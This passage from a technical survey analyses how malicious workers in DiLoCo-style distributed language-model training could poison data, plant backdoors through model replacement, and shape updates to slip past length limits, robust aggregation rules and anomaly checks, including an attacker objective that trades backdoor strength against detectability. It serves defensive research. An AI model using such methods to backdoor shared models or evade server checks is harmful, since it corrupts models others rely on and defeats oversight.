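The similarity between workers' updates also changed during training. It increased for random shards as the learning rate fell toward zero. For clustered shards, only its variation increased, and Douillard and colleagues suggest that each worker was settling into a different nearby local minimum of the loss. The learning rate γ cancels out of the simple formula, so these effects must come from the curvature part or from changes in the gradients themselves. A server that set its limit for acceptable submissions early in training could therefore reject too many honest workers near the end,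 or too few malicious ones.

These measurements cover long rounds and small models. Recent runs use rounds of 24 to 100 steps, for which the formula predicts much lower similarity unless larger batches have reduced the noise.

In *MuLoCo*, Thérien, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined rounds of 30 steps. MuLoCo is a version of DiLoCo that replaces AdamW with Muon for most of the model. Muon adjusts the update to each weight matrix to have about the same strength in every direction in which the matrix can change. With more than two workers, MuLoCo's loss stayed closer to that of data-parallel training with Muon than DiLoCo's did to that of data-parallel training with AdamW. At 15 billion parameters, 16 MuLoCo workers nearly matched a single one.

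To find out why, the researchers trained a 416-million-parameter model with ordinary data parallelism, then continued from a saved checkpoint with 2, 4, 8 or 16 workers, keeping the total batch the same. They compared the averaged pseudo-gradient from each run with the movement of a single worker that used the whole batch. With AdamW, the two directions agreed less, and agreement fell faster as workers were added. Agreement also varied more from one weight matrix to another.

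This differs from the DiLoCo measurement, which compared workers with each other, and it isolates effects that the simple formula omits. If the workers used SGD and stayed close to their starting weights, splitting a batch among more of them would not make the average pseudo-gradient less accurate. The decline must therefore come from curvature, the optimizer's rescaling or both, and the comparison with Muon indicates that the choice of optimizer matters a lot.

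Thérien and colleagues also compared the update from each of eight workers with the direction of their combined pseudo-gradient. All eight updates aligned with it to nearly the same degree under Muon, but some aligned much better than others under AdamW. The size of individual steps likewise varied erratically across workers under AdamW and was almost constant under Muon. Unusually poor alignment with the average would therefore be weaker evidence of cheating under AdamW than under Muon.

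Muon might also make false submissions easier to recognize by their length. Since the size of each step is nearly fixed, a server that knows the learning rate can calculate how far an honest worker's weights could move in H steps. Most honest submissions would be well below this limit because successive steps partly cancel, so the check would catch only large exaggerations. The MuLoCo experiments did not include attacks.

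A single similarity figure also does not show how unevenly the noise is distributed across directions. Belilovsky and colleagues ran 64 copies of the local training from the same weights and optimizer state, varying only the data. They calculated an anisotropy score, which is 0 when the noise is equally strong in every direction and higher when a few directions dominate.

| Anisotropy score | AdamW | Muon | SOAP | SPlus |
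|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 local step | 35 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 0.43 |
| After 30 local steps | 11 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

SOAP and SPlus, like Muon, take account of relationships between weights, whereas AdamW scales each weight separately. The score's definition implies that AdamW's noise after one step is as concentrated as noise spread evenly over about one direction in 1,200, and after 30 steps, over about one in 120. Longer rounds made AdamW's noise more even, but it remained much more concentrated than the other optimizers' noise.

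A deviation of the same size may be normal in one direction and extraordinary in another, and a server that checks only total distance would miss the difference. The loss is also more sensitive to changes along the noisy directions. Belilovsky and colleagues found that, with 64 AdamW workers, the curvature of the loss along a high-noise direction was 460 to 730 times the average for random directions. With SPlus it was only 1.5 times. A false component along AdamW's noisiest directions could therefore be both hard to notice and unusually harmful.

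### Separate optimizer states and unequal speeds

The workers in both the MuLoCo comparison and the anisotropy experiment began with the same optimizer state. In an actual DiLoCo run, the workers' AdamW averages m and s differ, so two workers that start a round with identical weights and receive identical text can still submit different pseudo-gradients. For example, if s is 1 for one worker and 4 for another, the same m moves the first worker's weight twice as far as the second's.

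Some of this difference is random, and some reflects the data. A worker whose shard seldom contains a certain word will usually have a small s for the weights specific to that word, so it takes a relatively large step when the word does appear. Other workers may have seen the word so often that their steps are smaller.

How long these differences last depends on how quickly the optimizer discounts old gradients. Thérien and colleagues set s to keep 99% of its previous value at each step. Gradients from earlier rounds then still make up 74% of the weight in s after a 30-step round, but less than 1% after 500 steps. A 500-step round therefore replaces almost all of the old gradients in each worker's s, but the new ones come from that worker's own shard, so differences caused by the data remain.

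Belilovsky and colleagues recommend a longer memory when each worker has a smaller batch, so that s always reflects about the same number of training examples. Under their rule, going from 8 to 64 workers with the same total batch would raise the 99% to about 99.87%. On a 512-million-parameter model with 64 workers, this change alone reduced DiLoCo's loss from 2.884 to 2.849. It should also make the scaling vary less between workers, although the researchers tested its effect on loss, not on security.

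Honest updates also differ because participants come and go, as they did in the Covenant-72B run. A newcomer can copy the shared weights but has no AdamW optimizer state unless somebody provides it. Its first submissions might look unusual for that reason alone.

DiLoCo also assumes that every worker completes the same number of steps. Douillard and colleagues list this as a limitation because faster workers must wait for slower ones. GASLoC, a method introduced in *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon, 2026), lets each worker take a different number of steps so that all finish at about the same time. Workers exchange weights with one or two random partners instead of the whole group.

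Pseudo-gradients are harder to compare when workers take different numbers of steps. With g² = 1, σ² = 1,000 and no heterogeneity, a worker that takes 500 steps typically produces a pseudo-gradient of length 866 (again in multiples of γ), while a slower worker that takes 250 produces one of length 559, which is 35% shorter. The similarity between the two is 0.26, compared with the 0.33 expected between two workers that each take 500 steps. Dividing each pseudo-gradient by its number of steps makes the slower worker's 29% longer than the other, because the slower worker has averaged out less noise. A server that allows unequal step counts needs to correct for both effects, and it has to know how many steps each worker really took.

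### When longer rounds make comparison easier

More local steps help a server most when the workers have similar data, noise accounts for most of the difference between their updates, and the learning rate is low enough to limit drift. Workers may often have similar data in ordinary language-model pretraining. Cagnasso and colleagues treat it as a setting in which all workers sample from one large collection of text and differ mainly in computing speed and bandwidth. The DiLoCo measurements support the prediction that updates in this setting become more similar as H increases, at least between 250 and 1,000 steps.

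If the workers hold different kinds of data, longer rounds help less once H is well above σ²/ζ². They can then make updates harder to compare if they let the workers settle into different solutions, or if curvature amplifies small differences. This change doesn't happen at the same H in every run, because the noise, the gradient and the learning rate all change during training.

When longer rounds make submissions easier to judge, a server could get much of the same advantage from short rounds by adding up each worker's recent submissions. If H = 50 and the server adds up the last ten, the similarity between two workers' totals in the simple model without heterogeneity is 0.33, the same as for one round of 500 steps. The workers also have less time to drift because they synchronize nine times along the way. The server sees ten intermediate submissions as well, but it must decide whether to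 accept the earlier ones before the total becomes informative.

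## What a malicious worker can submit

Honest updates vary, which makes a malicious worker's update somewhat harder to detect. The worker might run the official program on corrupted text, alter the program, or skip training and send arbitrary numbers. How it can exploit the variation depends on how far it departs from the prescribed training, and the number of local steps matters differently in each case.

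### Honest training on poisoned data

A data poisoner controls only its training data, but this hardly restricts it in the one-weight example. Worker C could submit −19.5, the value that raised the shared weight to 13, by honestly training for two steps on data whose best value is 36. Under plain gradient descent, the gradient grows with the distance to the best value, so extreme enough data can produce any pseudo-gradient.

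Language-model training gives a poisoner less freedom to choose the gradient, because the examples must be sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, point out that this makes it hard for poisoned data to imitate an update that an attacker writes directly. The poisoner also gains little from text that produces unusually large gradients, because AdamW soon rescales the steps to about their usual size.

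If AdamW moves a weight by at most roughly γ per step, a poisoner can move it by at most about γH in H steps. For γ = 0.0004, that is 0.0004 after one step, 0.012 after 30 and 0.2 after 500. To reach this maximum, the poisoned text would have to push the weight in the same direction at every step. If the steps go up and down at random, the weight typically moves only about γ√H, or 0.009 in 500 steps. The maximum is therefore about √H times the random movement, or 5.5 times at H = 30 and 22 times at H = 500. So longer rounds let a poisoner move weights further relative to the noise in honest updates, although no real text is likely to push every weight consistently.

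AdamW can exceed γ per step when gradients suddenly grow. With common settings, the running average m keeps 90% of its value at each step and the average of squares s keeps 99.9%, so m reacts much faster than s. If a weight has received almost no gradient for a long time and then receives a constant one, its steps peak at about 6.5γ. Over 500 steps it moves about 1,300γ, or 0.52, compared with 0.2 if each step were γ. This can happen to the weights that represent a rare word, and a backdoor's trigger may well be a rare word. If s keeps only 99%, as in the MuLoCo experiments, the total is about 580γ. The distance a worker can move a weight shrinks during training because operators usually lower γ. Douillard and colleagues note that their pseudo-gradients became shorter for this reason, so a limit that suits the start of a run is too loose near the end.

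Local steps also let the poisoner train its own copy for longer before the other workers' updates correct it. With H = 1, it computes only one gradient at the shared weights before receiving those corrections. After 500 steps, its copy may have learned a backdoor thoroughly, and the server adds 1/k of that change to the shared model. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) found that averaging canceled most of the poisoner's contribution and that the shared model quickly forgot the rest. On an image-classification task, a data poisoner needed to control 20% of the participants to do as well as a direct attacker with 1%.

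This protection is weaker in DiLoCo, where the same few workers usually take part in every round, whereas the federated server chose 10 of its 100 participants at random each time. The poisoner may also need little corrupted text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) concludes that the number of poisoned examples required hardly grows with the size of the model and its training data, so one worker's shard could easily hold enough.

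### Altered local training

A worker that controls its own software can train toward a different objective, or use another learning rate or number of steps. If it keeps AdamW, γ and H but replaces the language-modeling loss with the distance to a chosen set of weights, then at H = 500 it can come close to any target in which every weight is within about 0.2 of its starting value. Training on poisoned text could reach only a few of these targets.

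Even this limit no longer applies if the worker changes the other settings. Using a learning rate ten times higher, or taking ten times as many steps, raises the reach from 0.2 to 2. A worker with ordinary hardware would miss the deadline if it took the extra steps, but a higher learning rate takes no extra time. The server receives only the net change, so it cannot determine how many steps produced it.

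An attacker that wants to plant a backdoor often has no use for so much reach. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had their attacker make six passes through its images at an initial learning rate of 0.05, while honest participants made two passes at 0.1. The lower rate helped it find a backdoored model close to the current shared one. The attacker's objective also included a second term:

α × (loss on normal and backdoor examples) + (1 − α) × (how unusual the model looks to the server).

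The constant α sets the balance between planting the backdoor and avoiding detection. The anomaly term can represent anything the server is known to measure, such as distance or cosine similarity.

Longer rounds give the attacker more time for such training, but the attacker can also do it beforehand. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) describes an attack on a pipeline, in which each participant holds only some of a model's layers. The attacker, who controls one intermediate stage, first trains a backdoored substitute model offline and then introduces the backdoor gradually during the shared run. A DiLoCo worker has an easier task because it holds the whole model. It could use a change prepared in advance even if H were 1, although the change might fit less well because the shared weights would have changed in the meantime.

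### An arbitrary vector

A Byzantine worker does not have to train at all. In the one-weight example with H = 1, workers A and B honestly submit 4 and 3. C can still move the shared weight to 13 by submitting −16, compared with −19.5 when H = 2. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, state that in general one compromised worker can move a plain average anywhere. This is already true after a single local step, so more local steps cannot let the attacker move the average any further.

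Writing the vector directly also takes little compute. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (2026) studies distributed fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. In tests that included models of 6 and 13 billion parameters, direct manipulation poisoned the model faster than corrupted data did. After modest offline preparation, each malicious update took less than a millionth of a GPU-hour, or under four milliseconds on one GPU, whereas an honest DiLoCo round occupies a whole site for minutes.

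H can help this attacker only by affecting the server's defense. A server that rejects outliers has to tolerate the normal spread of honest submissions, which changes with H. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* notes that gradient noise can cause a large error in robust aggregation even when all workers draw from the same data, and that no server could separate honest from malicious workers if their data could differ without limit. The server also observes less of the training process in a long round, and it can't distinguish the sum of 500 honest steps and one added vector from the result of 500 slightly different steps.

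### Replacing the shared model

The simplest use of an arbitrary vector is model replacement, in which the attacker chooses the next shared model outright. Suppose the server uses plain averaging with outer learning rate η. Let R be the sum of the other workers' pseudo-gradients and Δₘ the malicious one. The new shared weights are

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − (η/k)(R + Δₘ).

To make θₜ equal to a chosen model X, the attacker solves for its own submission:

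Δₘ = (k/η)(θₜ₋₁ − X) − R.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues leave out R because the honest changes roughly cancel as the model converges. With η = 1, the attacker then multiplies its intended change by k, the number of workers. DiLoCo's outer momentum alters this factor and carries the change into later rounds.

Earlier in training, R is not small. If the attacker ignores R, the shared model becomes X plus the honest workers' progress, which is hardly a problem for an attacker that wants a model that works well and contains a backdoor. Honest workers make more progress in a longer round, so the shared model ends up further from X and the backdoor may be less reliable.

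In the 2018 experiments, one malicious participant attacked in a single round. The model's accuracy on the backdoor task, such as labeling cars with racing stripes as birds, immediately rose to almost 100% and then gradually declined. Its accuracy on the main task was unaffected. Data poisoning under the same conditions failed to introduce the backdoor. If honest participants in the image experiment used the same batch size as the attacker, they took about 20 local steps per round, close to the 24 to 100 steps in recent DiLoCo runs.

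The factor k does not depend on H, but H affects how conspicuous the enlarged submission is. With the earlier invented values of g² = 1 and σ² = 1,000, no heterogeneity, and lengths in multiples of γ, an honest pseudo-gradient has a typical length of 32 at H = 1, 229 at H = 50 and 866 at H = 500. If a backdoor requires a change of length 100, an attacker among eight workers must submit a vector of length 800. This is 25 times the typical honest length after one step and 3.5 times after 50, but slightly less than the honest length after 500.

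### What a length limit leaves open

A server can defend against model replacement by shrinking any pseudo-gradient longer than a maximum length L to that length. One worker can then move the shared weights by at most ηL/k in a round. This prevents an attacker from substituting a distant model in a single round, but it does not stop a backdoor that needs only a small change. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe an attacker that trains a backdoored model and enlarges the change only as far as the limit allows. This partial replacement still gave good backdoor accuracy. The attacker can also submit several acceptable changes over successive rounds.

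A limit on an update's length doesn't restrict its direction or how the length is divided among the weights. If each of 150 million weights in an honest update moves by about γ√H = 0.009, the update's total length is about 110. A malicious update of the same length could move a thousand weights by 3.5 each and leave almost all the others unchanged. According to Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, the defense Bulyan was a response to this weakness in methods that compare only total distance.

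By the reach estimate, an honest AdamW worker seldom moves a weight by more than γH, so the server could also cap each weight's movement at that value. An attacker that obeyed both limits could move about 300,000 weights by 0.2 each at H = 500, or 5 million weights by 0.012 each at H = 30. Longer rounds thus let an attacker concentrate its change in fewer weights. Averaging over eight workers would reduce the change in the shared model to an eighth, or 0.025 per affected weight at H = 500. Whether so few weights could hold a useful backdoor would depend on the model and the behavior.

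### Attacks that hide in the honest spread

Some servers use a robust aggregation rule instead of the average. For each weight, the coordinate-wise median takes the middle value, while the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Krum selects the submission closest to its nearest neighbors. Several attacks defeat these rules by using malicious submissions that stay within the range of honest ones.

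In the attack from *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), the malicious workers all submit the same vector. Each weight in it differs from the honest workers' mean by a small multiple of their standard deviation for that weight. Some honest workers are even further from the mean, so the malicious values don't stand out, but many small shifts in the same direction can still do a lot of damage.

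In a test with 51 workers on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, about 20% of the workers shifted every weight by one standard deviation. Relative to a run without an attack, accuracy fell by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan and 45% under the trimmed mean. Plain averaging did best, with a drop of 28%, because it diluted the malicious values with the honest ones. But plain averaging offers no protection against model replacement, so this result doesn't justify going without a defense.

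The experiments also support the link between how much honest workers' updates differ and how far an attacker can shift the result. Shifting all workers by one standard deviation lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 82.4% on handwritten digits, but from 59.6% to 20.9% on the harder CIFAR-10 images. Baruch and colleagues explain that workers' updates differ more in direction on a harder task, which an attacker can exploit.

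An attacker whose own workers have representative data can use them to estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest submissions without seeing them. This is harder with only one DiLoCo worker, because each additional honest example would require another full run of H steps. Data from earlier rounds might still give a rough estimate.

Inner-product manipulation uses a different statistic, the size of the honest mean relative to the spread around it. The inner product of two vectors, like their cosine similarity, is negative if they point in broadly opposite directions. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, observe that a robust rule may guarantee a result close to the honest mean but not one that points the same way. If the mean is short, a small error can reverse the result's direction. In their example, three honest workers submit −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of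 0.1, and two attackers submit −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which moves the weight in the wrong direction.

*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) describes both attacks with one formula. The malicious workers send the honest workers' mean plus a multiple of an attack vector. This vector is the negative of the standard deviations in *A Little Is Enough* and the negative of the mean in *Fall of Empires*.

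Longer rounds make fewer weights vulnerable to the second attack when workers have similar data. Xie and colleagues prove that when h honest workers form a bare majority, attackers can reverse the median for a weight, on average, if its mean gradient is smaller than the gradient's standard deviation divided by √(h − 1). With 13 honest workers out of 25, the threshold is 0.29 standard deviations. With H = 500 local steps, independent noise partly cancels over the round, so the mean gradient per step would have to be below 0.013 standard deviations of the single-step noise. The protection weakens late in training, because the mean gradient approaches zero while the noise remains.

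In the attacks of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, the attacker limits the distance between whole update vectors instead of the change to each weight. It starts from an estimate of the honest average and moves as far as the limit allows in a harmful direction, such as opposite to that average. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (2021) describes two such limits. In the min-max attack, the malicious update is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. In the min-sum attack, the sum of its squared distances to all the honest updates is no more than the largest such sum for an honest update.

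Neither attack requires knowledge of the server's rule. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report that attackers who knew neither the rule nor the honest workers' updates reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 44.5%, compared with 30.0% for the method of Baruch and colleagues.

Their setup aggregates individual gradients, so the results may not extend to long rounds. *FedReview* (2024) makes this objection because researchers usually test the min-max and min-sum attacks on gradients or on updates from a few steps. It finds that the min-max update cannot cancel the benefit of the honest updates in practical federated learning.

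### Arbitrary updates compared with poisoned data

In all these attacks, the worker writes the update directly, which generally does more damage in experiments than corrupting the data. In a test on handwritten digits with Krum as the defense, Fang and colleagues increased the error rate from 0.11 to 0.75 by manipulating the submitted models. Data-poisoning attacks, such as mislabeling examples, had limited success against the same kinds of defense.

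Such results could be due to poorly chosen poisoned data, so they do not settle whether arbitrary updates are inherently worse than data poisoning. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) argues that the two attacks are equivalent. The one-weight example illustrates why that can be true, since C could obtain −19.5 from suitable data. However, according to *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, the equivalence result covers only plain averaging.

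*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* concludes that, under robust aggregation, arbitrary updates harm performance on new examples more than data poisoning does. The proof concerns stability, which is how much the finished model's loss can change when one honest training example changes. Data poisoning by b of k workers adds an amount proportional to b/(k − b) to this change. If at least a third of the workers are malicious, arbitrary updates can add an amount at least proportional to √(b/(k − 2b)). For b = 3 and k = 8, these amounts are 0.6 and 1.22, leaving out constant factors. The gap widens as b approaches half of k.

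The difference arises because a poisoner must choose its data before training, and its updates remain gradients of a smooth loss. A Byzantine worker can watch the other workers' messages and completely change its behavior in response to a tiny change in them. Bounds on the training loss don't capture this distinction, because both kinds of attack can distort a single step equally badly.

The proof of the gap applies to convex losses and one robust rule, with aggregation after every step. Numerical tests with 15 workers also showed a gap when fewer than a third were malicious, which is the more likely case in DiLoCo, but no proof covers that range. Local steps might narrow the gap, because they increase what a malicious worker can do with poisoned data but not what it can do by submitting an arbitrary vector.

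### Fewer openings, but larger ones

A synchronous run of 64,000 steps gives an attacker 500 times as many chances to submit a malicious update as DiLoCo's 128 rounds. To compare the two, we need to multiply the number of chances by how much the attacker can do with each.

In this example, one of eight workers is malicious, the updates are combined by plain averaging, and the min-max limit applies. If honest updates typically lie at a distance d from their mean in unrelated directions, two of them are about 1.4d apart. A malicious update can then lie about d from the mean and still be within about 1.4d of every honest update, which moves the average by about d/8. The following table again uses g² = 1 and σ² = 1,000 and assumes that the attacker always pushes directly against the shared gradient. The last two columns compare the total push with the honest workers' useful movement over the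 run.

| H | Openings in 64,000 steps | Allowed displacement if ζ² = 0 | Useful movement canceled if ζ² = 0 | Useful movement canceled if ζ² = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64,000 | 32 | 395% | 396% |
| 50 | 1,280 | 224 | 56% | 59% |
| 500 | 128 | 707 | 18% | 25% |
| 2,000 | 32 | 1,414 | 9% | 20% |

The attacker could reverse training at H = 1 but would only slow it at H = 500. When noise causes the spread, the allowed displacement grows with √H, but the number of chances to submit one falls as 1/H. If lasting differences in the data cause most of the spread, the displacement grows in proportion to H, and longer rounds no longer reduce the total. The calculation ignores curvature, AdamW and changes in the gradient during training, so the trend is more meaningful than the percentages. The trend agrees with the finding in *FedReview* that the min-max attack is much less effective in practical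 federated learning.

The total also assumes that the attacker pushes in the same direction every round. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *PoisonedFL*, argue that many earlier attacks coordinate malicious workers within a round but not between rounds, so their pushes partly cancel. If the direction were random each round, the 128 pushes at H = 500 would typically add up to the length of about 11 pushes, and the 64,000 at H = 1 to about 253. A noise-limited push at H = 500 is 22 times as long as one at H = 1, so the two totals would be equal.

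The comparison changes if the attacker needs only one modest change to the model. For the backdoor of length 100, the attacker would need about 25 submissions of normal length at H = 1, but only one at H = 500. The 25 submissions would take only 25 training steps, so short rounds do not necessarily delay the attack, but they give the server 25 chances to notice that the same worker keeps pushing in the same unusual direction.

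## Robust averaging when workers take many local steps

A server that combines updates with a robust aggregation rule instead of a plain average can limit the influence of malicious workers without identifying them. How far attackers can still shift the result depends on how much the honest workers' updates differ, and therefore on the number of local steps, H. The remaining error grows with H in one published theory and falls in another.

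### Four rules applied to one weight

Suppose eight workers submit pseudo-gradients. For one weight, the six honest workers submit 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. The two malicious workers want the result to be as low as possible. They could both submit 0.8, the lowest honest value, or something extreme such as −100.

| Rule | Result if both submit 0.8 | Result if both submit −100 |
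|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.95 | −24.25 |
| Median | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping two from each end | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Krum | 0.9 | 1.0 |

In both attacks, trimming leaves 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.925. Trimming removes both malicious values, but it also removes the honest 1.1 and 1.2 from the other end, so the result is too low. The median of the eight values is 0.95, the average of the middle two (0.9 and 1.0).

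Krum normally compares whole vectors, but it works the same way on single numbers. For each submission, it adds up the squared distances to the k − b − 2 nearest others, in this case four, and selects the submission with the smallest total. When the two attackers submit −100, Krum picks an honest 1.0. If they submit 0.8 instead, submissions near that value have more close neighbors, and Krum picks 0.9.

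Against the cautious attack, the plain average does as well as the median and better than the other two rules, much as in the image experiment by Baruch and colleagues. The robust rules are useful because attackers gain nothing against them by being less cautious. A value below 0.8 would not lower the median or the trimmed mean any further than 0.8 does.

The remaining error grows with the spread of the honest values. If those values were 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 and the attackers submitted 0.6, the trimmed mean would be 0.85. Doubling the spread in this way doubles the error from 0.075 to 0.15.

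These rules can also discard useful learning when nobody attacks. Suppose only one of eight shards contains a rare word. For a weight specific to that word, one worker might submit 0.8 and the other seven 0. The plain average is 0.1, but the median and the trimmed mean are both 0, so the shared model learns nothing about the word. A backdoor triggered by a rare word would produce the same pattern. Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that filtering outliers may remove minority perspectives. In *Trial and Trust*, Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025) note that such rules can fail without any attack when some classes of data are much rarer than others. Assigning data to shards at random reduces the problem, because several workers are then likely to see the word.

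### A general definition of robustness

Allouah and colleagues use a definition that covers all three robust rules in the table. Let A be the output of the rule for k submissions w₁, …, wₖ. For any group S of k − b submissions, let m be the group's mean. The rule is robust with coefficient κ if

‖A − m‖² ≤ κ × (the average of ‖wᵢ − m‖² over the group S).

The condition must hold for every such group because the server does not know which group is the honest one. If the honest workers all submit the same vector, the right-hand side is zero for their group, and the rule must return exactly that vector. A plain average does not satisfy the definition for any κ, because one malicious vector can move the average arbitrarily far without changing the spread of the honest vectors.

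In the trimmed-mean example, the squared error is 0.075² = 0.0056 and the average squared distance of the honest values from their mean is 0.0167. Their ratio is 0.34, so κ must be at least that large. According to *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning*, the best achievable κ is of order b/(k − 2b), which is 0.5 for b = 2 and k = 8.

The trimmed mean reaches this order if the server first applies nearest-neighbor mixing, which replaces each submission with the average of the k − b submissions closest to it, including itself. Mixing reduces the spread among honest workers' submissions before the trimmed mean discards any values.

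### Two theories of longer rounds

Both theories concern how close training can get to a point where the gradient of the honest workers' average loss is zero. They give upper bounds on the average squared gradient, and part of each bound remains no matter how many rounds the run lasts.

Data and Diggavi (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning*, analyze workers that take H steps of SGD between synchronizations. Their server looks for a group of at least three quarters of the submissions whose spread is limited in every direction, and it estimates the mean of that group. Leaving out constants, batch size and a factor for the number of weights, the error that remains is of order

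H(σ² + ζ²).

Allouah and colleagues analyze FedRo, which is federated averaging with any rule that satisfies the definition above. If κ is of order b/k, as it is for a suitable rule when b is well below half of k, the remaining error is of order

(b/k)(σ²/H + ζ²).

The disagreement comes from two steps in the proofs, not from the learning rate, which both theories require to shrink as H grows. Data and Diggavi set the learning rate γ to 1/(8λH), and Allouah and colleagues allow at most 1/(16λH). Here λ is the largest curvature of the loss, meaning the fastest rate at which the gradient can change as the weights move.

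Data and Diggavi bound the variance of the noise in the sum of a worker's H gradients by H²σ², the value it would have if the noise were the same at every step. Allouah and colleagues use the fact that noise from different steps mostly cancels, which limits the variance to a constant times Hσ².

The other step converts the error in a whole round's update into the error of a single gradient. Since the update contains H gradients, the error has to be divided by H and the squared error by H². Allouah and colleagues do this, but the proof by Data and Diggavi divides the squared error only by H. This alone makes their bound grow. Even in their version where workers use all their data at every step, which removes gradient noise, the remaining error increases in proportion to H.

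The following table shows how much the two choices matter, with the invented values σ² = 1,000 and ζ² = 2 from the earlier examples. It leaves out the constants and the factor b/k.

| H | H(σ² + ζ²) | σ²/H + ζ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,002 | 1,002 |
| 50 | 50,100 | 22 |
| 500 | 501,000 | 4 |
| 2,000 | 2,004,000 | 2.5 |

The formulas do not contradict each other, because both are upper limits, and an upper limit can rise with H even if the actual error does not. The bound from Data and Diggavi also grows with H when there are no malicious workers, so it is poor evidence that long rounds help an attacker in particular. Allouah and colleagues recover the usual convergence rate of federated averaging without malicious workers. They also cite earlier work suggesting that no rule can improve on the order of their bound if it ignores which worker sent which update in earlier rounds.

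The falling bound therefore deserves more weight, but if γ must shrink as 1/H, a long round moves the model no further than a short one. In the one-weight example, worker A moves by 4 in a single step with γ = 0.5. If it takes two steps with γ = 0.25, it moves by 2 and then by 1.5, or 3.5 in total, so it uses twice as much data to go slightly less far. In effect, the worker has replaced one gradient with an average of H gradients computed at almost the same point, which is similar to using a batch H times larger. A server could get about the same protection at H = 1 by having workers use larger batches.

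DiLoCo uses local steps for a different purpose. Its workers are supposed to make hundreds of steps' worth of progress between synchronizations.

### Whether DiLoCo meets the condition on the learning rate

Douillard and colleagues apparently kept γ at 0.0004 for every round length they tried. The condition only sets a maximum for γ, so this choice satisfies it if 0.0004 is small enough for the longest round. A fixed γ satisfies the condition for every H up to 1/(16λγ), and longer rounds reduce the error throughout that range.

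The limit on the learning rate is almost certainly not met, although the comparison is only approximate. In the direction of greatest curvature, a worker that stays within the limit covers only about 6% of the distance to the minimum in a round. The one-weight example has curvature λ = 1 and H = 2 local steps, so its learning rate γ could be at most about 0.03. The example used 0.5, and the workers covered 75% of the distance to their own best values.

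Training normally uses much larger steps than the condition permits. Plain gradient descent becomes unstable in the most curved direction when γ exceeds 2/λ. Even a cautious choice of a tenth of that, 0.2/λ, is 3.2 times the condition's limit for a single local step and 1,600 times its limit at H = 500.

AdamW makes the comparison even harder because it divides each weight's update by √s. If a weight's gradients are typically around 0.001, AdamW multiplies them by about 0.4 instead of 0.0004. The theorem assumes plain SGD for the local steps and no outer momentum, so it would not cover DiLoCo even with a tiny γ.

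A method can behave as the theorem predicts even if it does not meet the theorem's sufficient condition. Douillard and colleagues found that cosine similarity rose between H = 250 and H = 1,000, which suggests that a robust rule would have become more accurate relative to the size of the update over that range, despite the large steps. However, their runs included no attacker.

### Tests with up to 35 local steps

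Allouah and colleagues tested their prediction by training small image classifiers with 5 to 35 local steps on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in which the workers' data differ. In each round, the server drew 26 of the 150 workers at random for FEMNIST and 29 for CIFAR-10. It aggregated their updates with nearest-neighbor mixing and a trimmed mean.

Thirty of the workers were malicious in the FEMNIST test. For CIFAR-10, the main text gives 15, but the table of settings in the appendix gives 30. The malicious workers used four attacks:

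- sign flipping, which reverses an honest update
- the attack from *Fall of Empires*
- the attack from *A Little Is Enough*
- mimic, in which the malicious workers all copy one honest worker and so give its data too much influence

Accuracy against the stronger attacks improved as H increased. The experiments followed the theory closely by setting γ to 1/H, so γ fell from 0.2 at H = 5 to 0.029 at H = 35. The number of rounds stayed at 500 for FEMNIST and 1,500 for CIFAR-10, while each participating worker took seven times as many steps per round at H = 35 as at H = 5. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra data. An operator choosing H for DiLoCo would usually hold the total number of steps fixed and accept fewer rounds.

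A more recent test, in *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), kept the learning rate fixed and had a less favorable result. The paper studies federated learning that gives more influence to workers with a high loss. The server holds 20 trusted examples of each class and uses them to compute the direction in which training on that class would move the model. It rejects updates that are too large or that do not resemble any mixture of these directions.

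Sun and colleagues varied H in one small experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Training ran for 1,000 rounds with ten honest workers, four malicious ones and a constant learning rate of 0.1. They tested seven attacks and recorded the lowest accuracy among them.

| H | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under the worst attack | Gap in points | Malicious updates rejected | Honest updates rejected |
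|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.95% | 92.35% | 1.6 | 88% | 5% |
| 2 | 94.98% | 91.33% | 3.7 | 81% | 8% |
| 5 | 96.06% | 91.45% | 4.6 | 79% | 8% |

More local steps improved training without an attack but slightly reduced accuracy under inner-product manipulation, the most damaging attack. Sun and colleagues explain that honest workers' updates drift away from the trusted directions as the workers make more local progress, which leaves more room for attacks that imitate a plausible mixture of classes. Accuracy under five of the other attacks stayed within 0.1 points of the run without an attack.

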